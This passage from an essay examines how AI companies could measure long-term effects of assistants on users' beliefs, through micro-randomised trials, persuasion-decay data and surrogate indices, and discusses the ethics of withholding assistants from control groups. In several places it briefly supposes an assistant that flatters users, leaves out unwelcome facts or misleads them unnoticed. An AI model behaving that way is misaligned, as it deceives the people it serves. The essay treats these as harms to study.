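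The logs also leave out most of what people believe. A man who changes his mind about immigration after a conversation may never mention the subject to the assistant again. If he does, he may phrase his view to suit what he expects the assistant to say. His vote, his conversations with friends and his use of other assistants aren't in the logs, and if he closes his account, the record stops. A company can count how often people return or ask follow-up questions, but these counts measure use rather than beliefs. In the experiment with hidden persuasion about basic income, the researchers surveyed participants to learn what they thought.

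### Randomising small behaviours

A company can make its future logs more informative by adding some randomness. In a micro-randomised trial, which Klasnja and colleagues proposed in 2015 for health apps, the software randomises the same person repeatedly. At each decision, it chooses among the options with fixed probabilities, records the choice and measures an outcome soon afterwards.

HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, is the best-known example. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes a 42-day trial with 37 adults. Up to five times a day, the app randomized whether to suggest some activity, unless its sensors indicated that the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. A suggestion increased the number of steps by 24%, according to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, but the effect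 faded after the early part of the trial.

Randomising each person repeatedly makes small trials more informative. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* notes that an app that makes one decision a day could randomise each person more than 100 times in four months. The outcome can also be the answer to a survey question. In a 60-day trial described in *Personalizing digital mental health*, people received one of six kinds of supportive text message or no message each day, each with a probability of one in seven, and rated their mood three hours later.

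Researchers have begun to use the design with language models. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) randomised each day which of five methods produced a person's motivational message. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the software chose one of four review activities with equal probability. The typical student received seven of these random assignments.

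Students gave the highest ratings to AI feedback combined with reflection on particular things they had said. They rated its usefulness 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for general reflection without feedback, a difference of 1.3 with an interval from 0.3 to 2.3. But students who did this activity used strong questions less in their next session. Strong questions were one of four skills that the software measured. The decline could be chance, because its interval only just excluded zero and the researchers tested several outcomes. Students also rated only 91 of the 171 sessions. Still, the result is a reason for an AI company not to rely on satisfaction ratings to measure how its assistant affects people.

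An assistant could use the same design whenever a user states a political opinion. It could mention the best counterargument with a probability of one half, record that probability, and follow up a small share of conversations with a survey question the next day. The company would then know the probabilities exactly, and both options would always be possible. This would be a sound way to measure how one extra counterargument affects the average user.

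Randomising each counterargument separately would be much less efficient for measuring the combined effect of hundreds of counterarguments than for measuring the effect of one. After ten decisions at even odds, only one user in 1,024 would have received a counterargument every time. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs for digital health, recommends micro-randomised trials for questions about the next few hours, and other designs for effects over weeks or months. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* also distinguishes short-term responses from more distant outcomes.

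The company could instead use the fact that some people receive more counterarguments than others by chance. After 100 decisions, the average user has received 50, and about two thirds of users have received between 45 and 55. Suppose each counterargument shifts an opinion by 0.04 points, so that 100 of them shift it by 4 points, and the standard deviation of opinions is 20. Detecting this effect from the chance differences would require surveying about 78,000 users. If the company instead ran an experiment in which half the participants always got the counterargument and half never did, it would need about 800. A company with hundreds of millions of users may be able to survey 78,000, but the calculation also assumes that the effects simply add up, which is part of what the company would want to find out.

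### The privacy cost of linking logs to surveys

To connect conversations with later beliefs, a company has to link each survey answer to a person's account. The resulting file combines what people asked about their illnesses, marriages or employers with what they think about politics. A leak or a court order could expose both, and the company might be tempted to use the file for advertising or to make its assistant more persuasive.

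Such research can collect a lot of detail. Ozolcer and Bae linked surveys of health literacy and self-confidence to conversations about health, and recorded how long people typed, when they paused or edited, and when they switched browser tabs. An ethics board approved the study and the students consented. Ozolcer and Bae later released the rated messages with identifying details removed, but the group was so small that someone who knew the participants might still recognise one of them.

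Asking users for consent to link their conversations to a survey protects them but changes the sample. Those who agree probably worry less about privacy than those who refuse, and may also trust the assistant more.

Randomising behaviours reduces the data the company needs. Off-policy evaluation requires the text of each conversation, because the weights depend on it. A randomised counterargument requires recording only that the subject came up, which option the software chose, the probability of that choice, and the survey answer. The company could delete the conversation before anyone analysed the results. Even this short record would reveal that a particular person had discussed, say, abortion with an assistant, so the company would still need consent and a deadline for unlinking the record from the account.

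## Can short-term effects stand in for years of exposure?

Keeping a control group away from an assistant for two weeks is far cheaper than for two years, and fewer members drop out or become exposed to the assistant. A company would therefore like to work out the long-term effect from short experiments.

### How weekly effects build up

Suppose each week of use moves a person's answer by e points, and a share r of past influence survives from one week to the next. The influence after n weeks is

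e + re + r²e + … + rⁿ⁻¹e = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As the weeks pass, this approaches e / (1 − r). The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off, the same shape Google found for ad blindness. In the table, e is 0.5 points.

| Share surviving each week (r) | Influence after two weeks | After two years | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 21.9 | 25 |

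The last two rows differ by 17 points after two years but by only 0.04 points after two weeks. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a two-week trial would need nearly 4 million people per group to tell them apart, even if the company already knew e. Researchers can therefore estimate e from a short trial but learn almost nothing about r. To estimate r, they have to end the exposure and survey people again later.

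### How long AI persuasion lasts

Several persuasion experiments have checked whether their effects last. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats had a five-minute chat with a bot that either explained how Republicans think about environmental policy or talked about cats and dogs. The political chat made them feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded a week later. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a separate test of a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of social media. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained after three weeks. In their 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

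*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including debating champions, and surveyed 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

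Conspiracy beliefs are the main exception. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that the drop in belief was about as large after two months as immediately after the conversation.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left | Weekly r, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' views | 1 week | Less than half | Below 0.5 |
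| Social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 0.84 |
| British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | About 0.8 |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all | About 1 |
| British policy, AI against humans | 10 months (median) | 14% | 0.96 |

Influence on political opinions probably doesn't fade at a constant rate. The one-month follow-up implies that 80% of the effect survived each week. At that rate, less than a thousandth of a point would have remained after ten months, but 1.9 points did. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and questions, but it suggests that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small remainder lasts much longer.

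That remainder could matter more over two years than the part that fades. Suppose each week of use adds 0.5 points, of which 14% is permanent and the rest fades by a quarter every week. About 39% of a week's effect would then remain after a month, which matches the 2025 follow-up. The fading part levels off at 1.7 points, while the permanent part grows by only 0.07 points a week but reaches 7.3 points after two years. This last figure is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the lasting share at ten months runs from 3% to 26%, which would put the permanent part anywhere from under 2 points to more than 13.

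The calculation also assumes that the hundredth week adds as much as the first, but by then people may already have heard the best arguments. Velez and colleagues saw no build-up from week to week in their eight-week experiment on basic income, but the standard errors of their weekly estimates were almost as large as the biggest estimate, so they could have missed a slow build-up. The estimated effect was larger after recent exposure, at 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening to discuss basic income in the day before the final survey, compared with 0.034 overall. An effect that fades quickly would produce this pattern, but people who happened to discuss such topics that day may also have differed in other ways.

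Experiments in which people discuss the same topic repeatedly could show whether later conversations add less influence than earlier ones. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on people who discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks, though that is still much shorter than two years.

It isn't clear why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasts so well, but it may be because people remember a fact that contradicts the theory. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by roughly 9 to 10 points even when the AI announced that it would try to persuade people. The AI was much less effective when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. If persuasion with facts does last longer than other kinds, r will depend on how an assistant influences people as well as on the subject, so a company couldn't use one value for everything.

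### Surrogate indices

A surrogate is a short-term measure that researchers use to predict a long-term outcome, as cancer researchers use tumour size to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction:

1. Run a short experiment and record the surrogates in both groups.
2. Find a second set of people for whom both the surrogates and the long-term outcome are known, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the surrogates.
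3. Use the model to predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose a company wants to know how a new version of its assistant will affect trust in doctors. After two weeks, the new version has raised trust in the assistant's medical advice by 3 points and lowered people's willingness to ask a doctor first by 2 points. In older data, each extra point of trust in the assistant is associated with 0.2 points less trust in doctors two years later, and each one-point drop in willingness to ask a doctor first is associated with 0.5 points less. The predicted effect on trust in doctors after two years is therefore −(3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5) = −1.6 points.

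The method needs three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: assignment in the experiment is random, or as good as random once analysts adjust for what they know about people.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. Among people with the same surrogates and background, knowing who was treated would not help to predict the outcome.
- Comparability: the surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of people.

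Athey and colleagues point out that the two datasets alone can't show whether surrogacy holds, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. They therefore tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them with a model built on data from three other sites. Six quarters of data were enough for a prediction close to the real long-term effect. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests.

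People's continued use of an assistant poses a further problem. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* explains that the standard surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a short treatment, not that of a continuing one. In the build-up model with r at 0.9, two weeks of use followed by nearly two years without it would leave almost no influence, while two years of continuous use would leave 5 points. Even a perfectly accurate surrogate index would estimate the effect of the two weeks of use when the company wanted the effect of the two years.

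The paper's alternative predicts the surrogates one period ahead, then repeatedly uses each period's predictions to predict the next. In two WeChat experiments, each with over a million users, this method reduced bias by about 60% compared with simpler forecasts. However, it assumes that the surrogates in one period capture everything about past exposure that matters later, which for beliefs would require a very good survey.

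### When a surrogate points the wrong way

The surrogate paradox occurs when a short-term measure indicates the wrong direction for the long-term effect. Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. According to Sigerson and colleagues, people put more effort into refining their searches but gradually lost confidence and returned less often. Heavy searchers are usually loyal users, so an index based on search activity could have made this harm look like a benefit.

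The same thing could happen with an assistant. People who ask many health questions may know more about health two years later because they were already curious. A version that gave vaguer answers would also make people ask more questions, but they would learn less. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that an unmeasured trait like curiosity can bias an index even if the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogates.

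The paradox can also arise because users leave at different rates. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, simulated a new algorithm that made recommendations 75% better for one group of users and 6% worse for a larger, more loyal group. The number of users rose for two periods as the first group grew, and a short test would have measured only this rise. The number then declined and fell below its original level at about the seventh period.

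### Evidence from long platform experiments

Netflix has published one of the most encouraging tests of surrogates. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 treatment groups from 200 experiments. An index based on 14 days of data led to the same launch decisions as 63 days of data about 95% of the time, and it never favoured a change that the longer data showed to be significantly harmful.

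That agreement overstates how well the index works. The index found only 65% of the changes that qualified for launch on the 63-day data, and 21% of the changes it recommended did not qualify. These figures imply that only about one change in ten qualified, so a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with the 63-day data about 90% of the time. The 63-day outcome was also easier to predict because it was an average that included the first 14 days. Netflix may still benefit from the index, because shorter tests let it try more changes, but the result provides little information about effects that take years to develop.

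In Pandora's 21-month experiment with audio ads, Goli and colleagues found that the effect of extra ads on listening kept growing for 12 to 15 months and ended up about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have suggested. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, listening took over a year to stabilise but subscriptions took less than six months, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*. Short-term estimates of two effects of the same change can therefore need different corrections.

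Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effects without using the random assignment. Several standard statistical methods suggested that more ads reduced paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them. Surrogate indices could have the same problem, because their second step usually relies on the same kind of non-experimental data.

Some effects reverse over time. In the best-known case, a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer penalties for low-quality content were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group initially saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, mostly because Facebook had switched off the penalties for clickbait and for sites that exist mainly to show ads. That figure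 comes from an internal Facebook document, and the later decline is from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The paper doesn't give the size of the decline, so the case is good evidence that an effect can reverse, but not of how large the reversal can be.

The short-term effect also reversed in two other cases. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the control group's after three months. Facebook users who received only relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.

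The experts convened by Sigerson and colleagues nevertheless consider reversals rare, and think the literature exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft's experimenters looked for a significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The experts are probably right about most product changes, but they also said reversals are more common with content quality, pricing, and games that get more money out of players.

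The overall rate can be low even if the rate in one of these areas is high. If 10 of 1,000 experiments reverse, and 8 of those are among 40 changes to content quality, the rate is 1% overall but 20% for content quality. An assistant that flatters its users or leaves out unwelcome facts is more like clickbait than a new button, so the 20% would be the more relevant figure. Nobody knows the real rates, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because companies run few long experiments.

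### Why beliefs are harder to predict than engagement

These results mostly concern engagement (how much people use a product), and the best surrogate for long-term engagement is often early engagement. The equivalent for beliefs would be to ask a survey question after two weeks and multiply the effect by a conversion factor to estimate the effect at two years. In the build-up table, the right factor is 1.3, 5 or 22, depending on r.

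Engagement also partly corrects itself. People who keep clicking on disappointing articles eventually notice and visit less, which probably explains the reversal at Facebook. But people may never notice that an assistant has misled them. In the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. A false belief could last for years without changing how much someone uses the assistant.

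Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking on platforms seldom move measures such as well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. Companies therefore have few measured effects on attitudes from which to learn a surrogate, and no collection of experiments has tracked how assistants affect beliefs over years. According to Sigerson and colleagues, learning a surrogate index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and an index works well only for changes similar to those it was built on. An index based on five survey questions would need at least five long experiments on assistants, each with its own control group.

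## When is it ethical to withhold an assistant?

A long experiment on assistants would keep some people from using a product that many find useful, to gain knowledge that mainly benefits others. Doctors face the same conflict when they give half the people in a trial a placebo, which looks like the treatment but has no active ingredient. Most of the rules about what researchers may withhold from a control group therefore come from medicine.

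### Equipoise and its critics

Doctors are supposed to offer each patient the best treatment they know of, but a randomised trial assigns treatments by chance. The usual way to reconcile the two is to require equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which arm is better for participants. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that people had misunderstood this requirement to mean that the investigator must see the evidence as exactly balanced, which Freedman called theoretical equipoise. A hunch or the first few results would upset that balance, and few researchers would start a trial without some reason to think the new treatment promising.

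Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. Investigators can then firmly prefer one treatment, and even want it for their own families, as long as they accept that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also be designed so that, if successful, it could reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement. It should stop once no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour the losing treatment.

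Critics think this protects patients less than it seems to. If 70% of specialists prefer treatment B, clinical equipoise still holds, but a patient who knew this would probably choose B over random assignment. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2002 that doctors have to act on the balance of evidence even when it falls short of proof. Evans and London replied to Hellman in *Equipoise and the Criteria for Reasonable Action*, defending a form of equipoise as a standard for starting and stopping trials. Freedman defended clinical equipoise by arguing that good medicine depends on what the profession can agree on, so a preference that wouldn't convince other doctors has no special moral weight.

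Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that a researcher isn't acting as the participant's doctor. In their view, a trial should avoid exploiting people by keeping risks reasonable and getting real consent, but it doesn't have to match the best available care. This view fits an AI company better than Freedman's does, because the company never promised its users the best treatment.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

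The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the best-known international statement of ethics for medical research. It requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one, but allows a placebo or no treatment in two cases:

- No proven treatment exists.
- There are compelling scientific reasons why the trial needs such a control group, and going without the best proven treatment doesn't expose participants to additional risks of serious or irreversible harm.

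Before a trial starts, its sponsors and researchers must also arrange for participants to get the treatment afterwards if they still need it and it proves beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics committee can approve exceptions to this requirement. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without reprisal. Researchers must publish negative and inconclusive results as well as positive ones.

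The declaration covers medical research, so it would probably apply to a trial of whether an assistant makes people depressed, but not to a trial of whether it changes their views on immigration. It also has no legal force of its own. Still, a company that asks people to go without an assistant for two years would need a good reason to follow weaker rules.

### How the COVID-19 vaccine trials lost their control groups

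In late 2020, tens of thousands of volunteers were receiving placebos in COVID-19 vaccine trials, several of which were meant to follow people for two years. That December, US regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines for emergency use after trials found them about 95% effective over roughly two months. The placebo groups were now going without a proven vaccine.

The case for continuing to withhold the vaccine from the control group was that two months of data show little about how long protection lasts or whether harm appears later. Vaccines were also scarce, so many young, healthy volunteers would have had to wait for one even outside the trial.

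The case for ending the placebo groups was the danger to the volunteers. During the blinded part of Moderna's trial, 106 of the 15,166 people in the placebo group developed severe COVID-19, compared with 2 in a vaccine group of about the same size (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*). That is roughly seven extra severe cases per thousand in a few months, which is hard to reconcile with the Declaration of Helsinki's limit on serious harm. Refusing to vaccinate the placebo groups wouldn't have kept them intact for long anyway, because people could leave as soon as they were eligible for a vaccine elsewhere.

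| Trial | What happened to the placebo group |
|---|---|
| Moderna | Learned their assignment and could have the vaccine; 12,649 of 15,166 (83%) took it in the trial |
| Pfizer | Could learn their assignment and have the vaccine; 93% of all participants had moved to open follow-up by 13 March 2021 |
| AstraZeneca (US, Chile and Peru) | Could learn their assignment and get another company's vaccine; 91% of all participants were unblinded |
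| Johnson & Johnson | Could have the vaccine openly |
| Novavax | Got the vaccine in a blinded crossover from April 2021, unless they had already chosen to learn their assignment |

The Moderna figure comes from Baden, El Sahly and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*, and the AstraZeneca figure from *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)*. Citing Moderna, Doshi (2021) reported in *Does the FDA think these data justify the first full approval* that 98% of the company's placebo group had been vaccinated. Moderna may have left out people who had quit the trial, or counted vaccinations given outside it.

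Doshi's main complaint was that only 7% of Pfizer's participants had reached six months of blinded follow-up. The vaccine's efficacy had fallen from 96% in the first two months to 84% after four months, and the trial could no longer reliably show how it changed after that.

Moderna's later results show how misleading the remaining comparisons could be. During one Omicron wave in 2022, the recorded COVID-19 rate was three times as high among participants who had taken a booster as among those who hadn't (30.8 cases per 1,000 person-months against 10.3). Baden and colleagues warn against causal conclusions because participants weren't randomly assigned to get boosters. Some of the unboosted may also have effectively left the study and stopped reporting infections.

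In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, giving the placebo group the vaccine was easier to justify than telling participants which group they had been in. In The BMJ's article *Covid-19*, Pfizer described switching to the vaccine as optional and said it would encourage people to stay blinded. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre in Washington, argued that regulators could have made a blinded crossover a condition of full approval.

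### How a blinded crossover works

A blinded crossover gives the placebo group the vaccine without revealing who had which injection first. Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues, in *A Deferred-Vaccination Design to Assess Durability of COVID-19 Vaccine Effect*, explain it with an invented trial that has two equal groups:

1. In the first period, 125 people in the placebo group and 25 in the vaccine group get COVID-19. The vaccine's efficacy is 1 − 25/125 = 80%.
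2. Everyone then gets a second set of injections. The placebo group receives the vaccine and the vaccine group receives a placebo, so everyone is now vaccinated but nobody knows when.
3. In the second period, 41 people who had the vaccine early and 39 who had it late get COVID-19.
4. The researchers assume that the vaccine protects the late group as well as it first protected the early group. Without any vaccine, the late group would then have had five times as many cases, or 39 × 125/25 = 195.
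5. The early group's efficacy in the second period is therefore 1 − 41/195 = 79%, so almost no protection has been lost.

If the second period had instead produced 53 cases in the early group and 9 in the late group, the estimate would be −18%, with a confidence interval from −209% to 51%. Those numbers would be good evidence that the vaccine's protection had faded, but because the interval is so wide, the negative estimate would be poor evidence that the vaccine had become harmful.

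The method allows the virus to be more common in one period than the other, but it needs most people to stay in the trial and the two groups to remain comparable. If many vulnerable people leave the placebo group during the first period because they fall ill, that group, vaccinated late, will look healthier in the second, and the vaccine will seem to fade faster than it does. If a new variant appears, the crossover could show whether early and late vaccination protect equally well against it, but not whether either protects at all.

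Follmann and colleagues calculated that a crossover could be about as good as a continuing placebo group at detecting fading protection, but much worse at detecting late harm. Each estimate also depends on all the earlier ones, so a short or noisy first period makes all the later ones less reliable. They therefore recommend keeping the original placebo group for as long as is justified.

The same idea works for opinions if we use differences instead of ratios. Suppose a random half of users get a new behaviour in January and the other half get it in July. The early group is 3 points ahead in July and 2 points ahead in December. By December the late group has also had six months of exposure, which should have moved it by 3 points, so the estimated effect of a full year is 3 + 2 = 5 points. The company could make this estimate even though it would have no unexposed users after July.

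The estimate would be wrong if the first six months with the assistant affected the late group differently from the early group, which is likely if the company replaces the underlying model in between. Blinding is possible only for fairly subtle behaviours.

### Which group bears the risk?

Either group in a trial of assistants could bear the greater risk, whereas in the vaccine trials it was clearly the placebo group. Controls might lose help with studying or work, and some developers refuse to work without AI even when paid. A man who would have asked an assistant about his chest pain, and been told to call an ambulance, could die without that advice. But two of the loneliness trials suggest that heavier use can make people slightly lonelier.

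Experts can honestly disagree about whether assistants are good for people overall, so something like clinical equipoise probably exists on that question. But it doesn't exist for every user. A blind woman who relies on an assistant to read her letters would be worse off without it, so a fair trial would exclude her.

Freedman's standard also relies on a profession that can judge when a disagreement is reasonable. No such profession exists for assistants, and a company's staff might find it convenient to see uncertainty about its product. People outside the company should therefore decide whether equipoise exists and when it has ended.

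Freedman's rule requires that a trial be able to settle the question, which is harder than it seems. If 90% of the controls use a rival's assistant, a holdout with 3,000 people per group is far too small to do so. The rule would therefore forbid it, even if the inconvenience to the controls were small.

The company can easily follow the Declaration of Helsinki's rule on post-trial access by restoring the control group's access, but that wouldn't make up for two years of missed practice or a job lost to someone who had an assistant. The rule also doesn't cover harm to the treatment group. If two years of use made people worse at judging evidence, the company would owe them at least an explanation, and perhaps help in recovering the skill.

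### Withholding everything, a safety fix or one behaviour

Withholding all access imposes the most on users, so a company should do it only with volunteers who know what they are giving up and can return at any time. If the volunteers can use rival assistants, the experiment is less harmful but also less informative. Asking them to avoid rivals too gives a better comparison but makes the company more responsible for whatever they lose.

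Keeping people on an older version can be harder to justify than withholding the assistant entirely, because the new version may fix known dangers, such as a tendency to encourage delusions or give unsafe medical advice. Once the company has good evidence that a fix works, it is no longer really uncertain which version is safer. Withholding the fix from people who don't know about it would then break both Freedman's rule and Helsinki's. Facebook's group with fewer penalties for low-quality content is a similar case, although clickbait is much less dangerous.

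When a control group uses an old version of the assistant, researchers can add the safety fixes to that version and withhold only the other changes. This takes engineering time, and the experiment no longer measures the effect of the fixes, but that seems a reasonable trade-off. An untested fix is different because it can fail or do harm, for example by making the assistant refuse to discuss a user's symptoms. A short randomised test with a rule for stopping early may be the best way to find out whether it does.

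Turning one behaviour off is usually the easiest to defend, especially if the company would be willing to ship either setting to everyone. Making an assistant flatter a random group less than usual carries little risk, while increasing the flattery would deliberately expose people to something the company suspects is harmful. The two tests could produce similar information, so the company should choose the one that reduces flattery.

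### Minors and people in crisis

Children can't give legally valid consent, so under the Declaration of Helsinki a parent has to agree, and the child should too if able to. For a 13-year-old, going without an assistant for a few months may well be safer than using one. A test that gives some children a warmer or more engaging version is harder to justify, because a parent may agree to it without knowing how attached the child could become.

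A company shouldn't randomise people in crisis to a response it believes is worse. It could compare two responses that clinicians consider equally good, such as two ways of suggesting a helpline. It should also exclude people at high risk from any experiment that withholds access, even if they volunteer, because an assistant may be the only place where some of them talk about how they feel.

Excluding vulnerable people from a trial protects them but can hide the most important effects. Suppose assistants move 2% of users by 20 points and everyone else by 1 point. The average effect is 1.38 points, but a trial that leaves out the 2% would measure 1 point, and its data would show no sign of the larger effect. The company would have to study those people in other ways, such as reviewing conversations and interviewing users who agree to it.

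Some participants will also enter a crisis after the trial begins. An assistant's safety systems may detect this in the treatment group's conversations, but the control group has no conversations to check. The company would need to contact both groups regularly, with the same questions and the same offer of help. This contact could make people feel better, which may shrink the difference between the groups, but missing someone in the control group who needs help would be worse.

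### Consent in platform experiments

Platforms usually run experiments without telling the people in them. The best-known case became public in 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published a study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods between people. In the experiment, which involved 689,003 people, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in users' newsfeeds for a week in January 2012. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, about one fewer per thousand words.

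The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without asking. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. That is a weak argument, since few people read such policies and this one didn't mention research until months after the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and the lack of a way to opt out, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule.

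The Common Rule is the set of US regulations that requires ethics review, and usually consent, for research on people. It mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or funds, so it mostly doesn't apply to experiments that companies pay for themselves. However, Maryland extends it to all research on people in the state, and separate federal rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices. Hancock's university, Cornell, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data itself. In the European Union, data protection law has stricter rules for information about health and political opinions, which a study of influence would collect. Ordinary product tests seldom need review by an ethics board anywhere.

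Users may object to experiments even when they wouldn't object to the things being tested. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 on 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist, and could print it on their badges or display it on a poster. People generally accepted either policy for all patients, but were more likely to disapprove if the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which saved more lives.

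Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averaging people's ratings could produce this result even if nobody objects to randomisation itself. Suppose half of people rate the badge 5 and the poster 3 on a five-point scale, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 4. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 3.

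Meyer's team tested this in 2020 by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Many rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less, so the averages can't explain the whole effect. Researchers still dispute how widely the effect applies. In 2023, Nina Mazar and colleagues argued that it doesn't generalise well to other situations.

If the aversion to experiments is real, it gives companies a bad incentive. A company that tests a more agreeable assistant on 1% of its users may face a scandal, while one that gives it to everyone without a test exposes a hundred times as many people and learns less. This argument supports experiments only when both options are acceptable. It doesn't justify giving people a version with a known defect, or withholding an assistant for a year without asking them first.

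For small changes, a company could ask for general permission in advance, let people opt out, and later publish what it tested. It could describe the kind of experiment without revealing which group anyone is in. For anything that might affect health, close relationships or political opinions, specific consent seems better, even though the people who agree will be less representative of all users.

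### The duty to publish

People who give up an assistant for research can reasonably expect the results to become public. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes November 2025 court filings that allege Meta did not make public the results of Project Mercury, a 2020 study it worked on with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

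The filings, by lawyers for US school districts, allege that Meta then ended the research and blamed the findings on negative media coverage of the company. One employee reportedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared staying silent about the results to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. The suit, as quoted by Fast Company, also claims that Meta lied to Congress about what it knew.

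Meta's spokesman Andy Stone answered that the study's method was flawed. People who have heard that social media is bad for them may expect to feel better after quitting, and report that they do. In a statement quoted by LegalReader, Stone said that the study piloted a design meant to overcome this effect, and that Meta stopped because the design didn't work.

This is a serious objection, because people who take a break from Facebook know they are doing it. The same problem affects every experiment in which people give up an assistant. But it is a reason to doubt the size of the effect, and Meta could have published the result with that warning. Helsinki's rule covers inconclusive results too, although it doesn't bind Meta. Meta let outside academics publish the deactivation experiments it ran around the 2020 election, and a 2025 paper from that project also found a small improvement in people's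 emotional state after they left Facebook.

Outsiders can't yet judge who is right about Project Mercury. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations, the underlying documents were not public when the filings appeared, and Meta disputed the allegations and asked the court to strike the documents. Juries in two cases have since concluded that Meta misled users about the safety of its platforms, according to NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Those verdicts don't settle whether the one-week study was sound.

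Other companies might conclude from the case that it is safer not to run such studies, since there would then be no results to use against them in a lawsuit. Freedman's rule requires a trial that could settle a disagreement among experts. Because experts can't be persuaded by results they never see, a study may not meet this requirement if the company running it keeps the right to suppress the results.

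## What can replace a control group that no longer exists?

HIV researchers have already lost a control group because the drugs they were testing worked. People without HIV can take Truvada, a daily pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) pill, to avoid catching it. Truvada cuts the risk by about 90–95% if people take it as directed, so researchers testing a newer drug can't ethically give half the participants a placebo. They can compare the new drug with Truvada, but then few people in either group become infected. The trial can therefore need more than 15,000 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one person followed for a year), according to *Challenges in estimating the counterfactual placebo HIV incidence rate* (Kansiime, Hansen and colleagues, 2024).

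Some trials therefore use a counterfactual placebo, which is an estimate of the infection rate that a placebo group would have had. In the PURPOSE 1 trial of lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, the estimate came from the young women who turned up to be screened:

1. The researchers invited women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda who were not taking PrEP and had not had an HIV test in the past three months. They tested 8,094 of them, and 504 had HIV.
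2. A second laboratory test separated recent infections from older ones, using the fact that antibodies bind to the virus more tightly as months pass. It classified 92 infections as recent.
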